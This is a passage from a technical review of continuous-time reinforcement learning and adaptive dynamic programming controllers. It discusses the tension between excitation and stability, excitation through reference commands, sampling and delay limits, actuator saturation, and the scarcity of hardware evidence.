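Synchronous policy iteration ran into the conflict between excitation and stability even though it doesn't invert a data matrix. With seven features, probing signals with an amplitude above about 3.5 eventually made the state diverge, and weaker ones left the weights stuck. On the pendulum, the weights got stuck because the critic's update divides by (1 + |σ|²)². For |σ| = 100, this reduces the learning rate along σ to about a ten-thousandth of the gain. Raising the gain a hundredfold didn't fix this. The design by Makumi and colleagues divides by a similar expression only once, so large regressors don't stop its learning in this way.

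The evidence against synchronous policy iteration is weaker than it looks in the table. Wallace and Si found no gains that made the original actor update stable in their examples. They then used a modified update from published code for an earlier version of the method. They acknowledge that the original stability proof doesn't cover this update, so their later runs don't test the theorem. Their failure to find working gains is still a serious practical result.

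The other failures don't refute any theorem either. The proofs guarantee good approximation with "sufficiently many" features but don't specify how many, and the numerical problems began before the methods had enough. The review also leaves out Bellman error extrapolation, which gives the critic informative data without disturbing the system, so its results don't transfer directly to Makumi and colleagues' critic. But their deep identifier must learn from the real trajectory, where good control still conflicts with informative data.

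The developers of the four methods do not seem to have published a rebuttal. Song, Wu and colleagues featured the review in *CIS Publication Spotlight*, which draws attention to papers but does not independently test them.

### Exciting the system through its commands

Wallace and Si addressed this by adding the excitation to the reference command instead of the control input. In the system dx/dt = x + u with u = −kx + d, a constant probing signal d moves the state by d/(k − 1), which is half of d at k = 3 and a tenth at k = 11. A good controller thus suppresses the signal that is supposed to excite the system. But it is built to follow commands, so excitation in the reference still moves the state. With u = −k(x − r), where r is the reference command, the state moves to kr/(k − 1), which is 1.5r at k = 3 and 1.1r at k = 11.

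In *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wallace and Si (2023) combine such commands with the usual probing noise and split a system into smaller loops where its physics allows. A quadratic value function of four state variables has ten weights, while two loops of two variables have only three weights each. Their example is a simulated hypersonic vehicle, whose speed and flight-path angle form natural loops.

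The methods have proofs of convergence and stability, but only for learning the optimal linear controller for the system's linearisation around the target, using data from the nonlinear system. The learner also needs an initial stabilising controller, the control effectiveness g, and at least a nominal model of the nonlinear part of the drift. Learning a linear controller avoids the need to choose features, but it does not provide the nonlinear optimum far from the target.

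Further versions followed. Wallace and Si (2023), in *Modulation-Enhanced Excitation for Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Symmetric Kronecker Products*, use knowledge of the dynamics to make the regression better conditioned. The simplest way to do this is rescaling. Two independent features with typical sizes of 1 and 1,000 give a condition number of about 1,000, which falls to about 1 when both have the same scale. Wallace and Si (2024), in *A New, Physics-Informed Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Performance Guarantees*, again use reference commands for exploration and assume known physical dynamics. Wallace and Si (2025), in *Integral Performance Approximation for Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Control*, report high data efficiency and robust control in three environments, including the hypersonic vehicle.

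### Sampled, delayed and limited control

The failures in the review can't be due to a slow control computer, because Wallace and Si used an adaptive solver that imitates continuous time closely. A real controller measures the state at intervals and holds its output in between. If it applies u = −3x to the small system and updates every h seconds, the state is multiplied by

3 − 2e^h

at each update. The magnitude is below 1 only if h is below ln 2, or about 0.69 seconds. The continuous-time proof applies to the same policy and contains no such limit.

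Learning components can need much faster updates than the system itself. The observer in Makumi and colleagues' simulation has gains of 30 and 100. If a computer updates it in Euler steps, adding each rate of change times the step length to the current value, its errors grow when the steps are longer than about 0.02 seconds. The paper doesn't give a sampling period.

Meeting the continuous-time conditions can make the sampled version worse. The observer's proof requires a sign-term gain of 68 at the starting state. With steps of 0.01 seconds, that gain would shift the drift estimate by up to 0.7 at every step. The estimate would keep jittering after the true drift had reached zero, and the network would train on the jittering estimate.

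An analysis in discrete time avoids part of this gap. In *Toward Reliable Designs of Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning Tracking Control for Euler-Lagrange Systems*, Yao, Si and colleagues (2021) combine a stabilising feedback controller with an actor and a critic and prove stability for the sampled equations, but they obtain these equations from an Euler approximation. For the small system with u = −3x, the approximation multiplies the state by 1 − 2h at each step, which is stable for any h below 1. At h = 0.8 the approximate factor is −0.6 but the true factor is −1.45, so a correct proof about the approximate equations would certify an unstable system. The approximation is good when steps are short, but a bound on its error is needed to prove how short they must be. Their actor's training signal also depends on an initial estimate of the machine's inertia and treats the disturbance as zero.

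*Stability Analysis of Batch Offline Action-Dependent Heuristic Dynamic Programming* (2025), also in discrete time, extends earlier results for networks with one hidden layer to a deep critic and actor that learn from collected data in batches.

Delay has a similar effect to slow sampling. In the small system, the policy u = −3x tolerates a delay of up to about 0.44 seconds between measurement and action. With u = −10x, the limit is 0.15 seconds. A learner that raises its gain after a fault can therefore reduce the tolerable delay below the actual delay, much as it can excite the unmodelled dynamics described earlier.

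If the state measurement drops out, a controller can run on its model's predictions. Patil and colleagues simulate this with a robot arm and an underwater vehicle and derive dwell-time conditions for it. These conditions are necessary because an unstable system amplifies prediction errors. In the small system, the errors double about every 0.7 seconds without feedback.

Actuator limits restrict what any policy can achieve. If |u| can't exceed 1 in the small system, no controller can correct a deviation larger than 1, so a stability guarantee proved without input limits fails for those deviations.

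Actuator limits also corrupt learning, as the control faults discussed earlier do. At x = 0.8, the policy u = −3x commands −2.4 but the actuator delivers −1. If the learner uses the commanded input, it estimates the drift as 2.75x instead of x. The optimal gain for that estimate is 6, so the controller then commands twice as much from an actuator that is already at its limit. Recording the delivered input would prevent this error. Some ADP designs also build the limit into the cost function, as Vamvoudakis and colleagues did for the Van der Pol oscillator.

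### Evidence from hardware

Most tests of these designs are still simulations, including those of the deep identifiers by Makumi and colleagues and by Patil and colleagues, and those of more recent applications. For example, *An Actor-Critic-Identifier Control Design for Increasing Energy Efficiency of Automated Electric Vehicles* (2026) uses an identifier to learn how a vehicle's control inputs affect its power consumption. It derives its update laws from a Lyapunov analysis and tests the design in simulation.

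Wallace and Si found the same pattern in the older literature. They credit discrete-time reinforcement learning with applications such as ground robots and wearable robots that support walking. But studies that tried to apply continuous-time methods to realistic systems generally simplified the problem first. One on quadrotors neglected the motors' dynamics, and one on wheeled robots modelled the robot as a linearised inverted pendulum.

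Researchers have also tested ADP controllers on real wheeled robots in tracking experiments. These trials expose the controller to sampling, delay, friction and sensor noise together, which no simulation does fully. They are good evidence that the design works on that robot and that path. To show that a theorem explains the result, the researchers would also have to publish the gains, the bounds they assumed and the smallest eigenvalue of the data matrix throughout the run. Readers could then repeat the arithmetic above and check whether the guarantee held. If the eigenvalue fell to zero halfway through, the guarantee no longer held, even if the robot stayed on its path.
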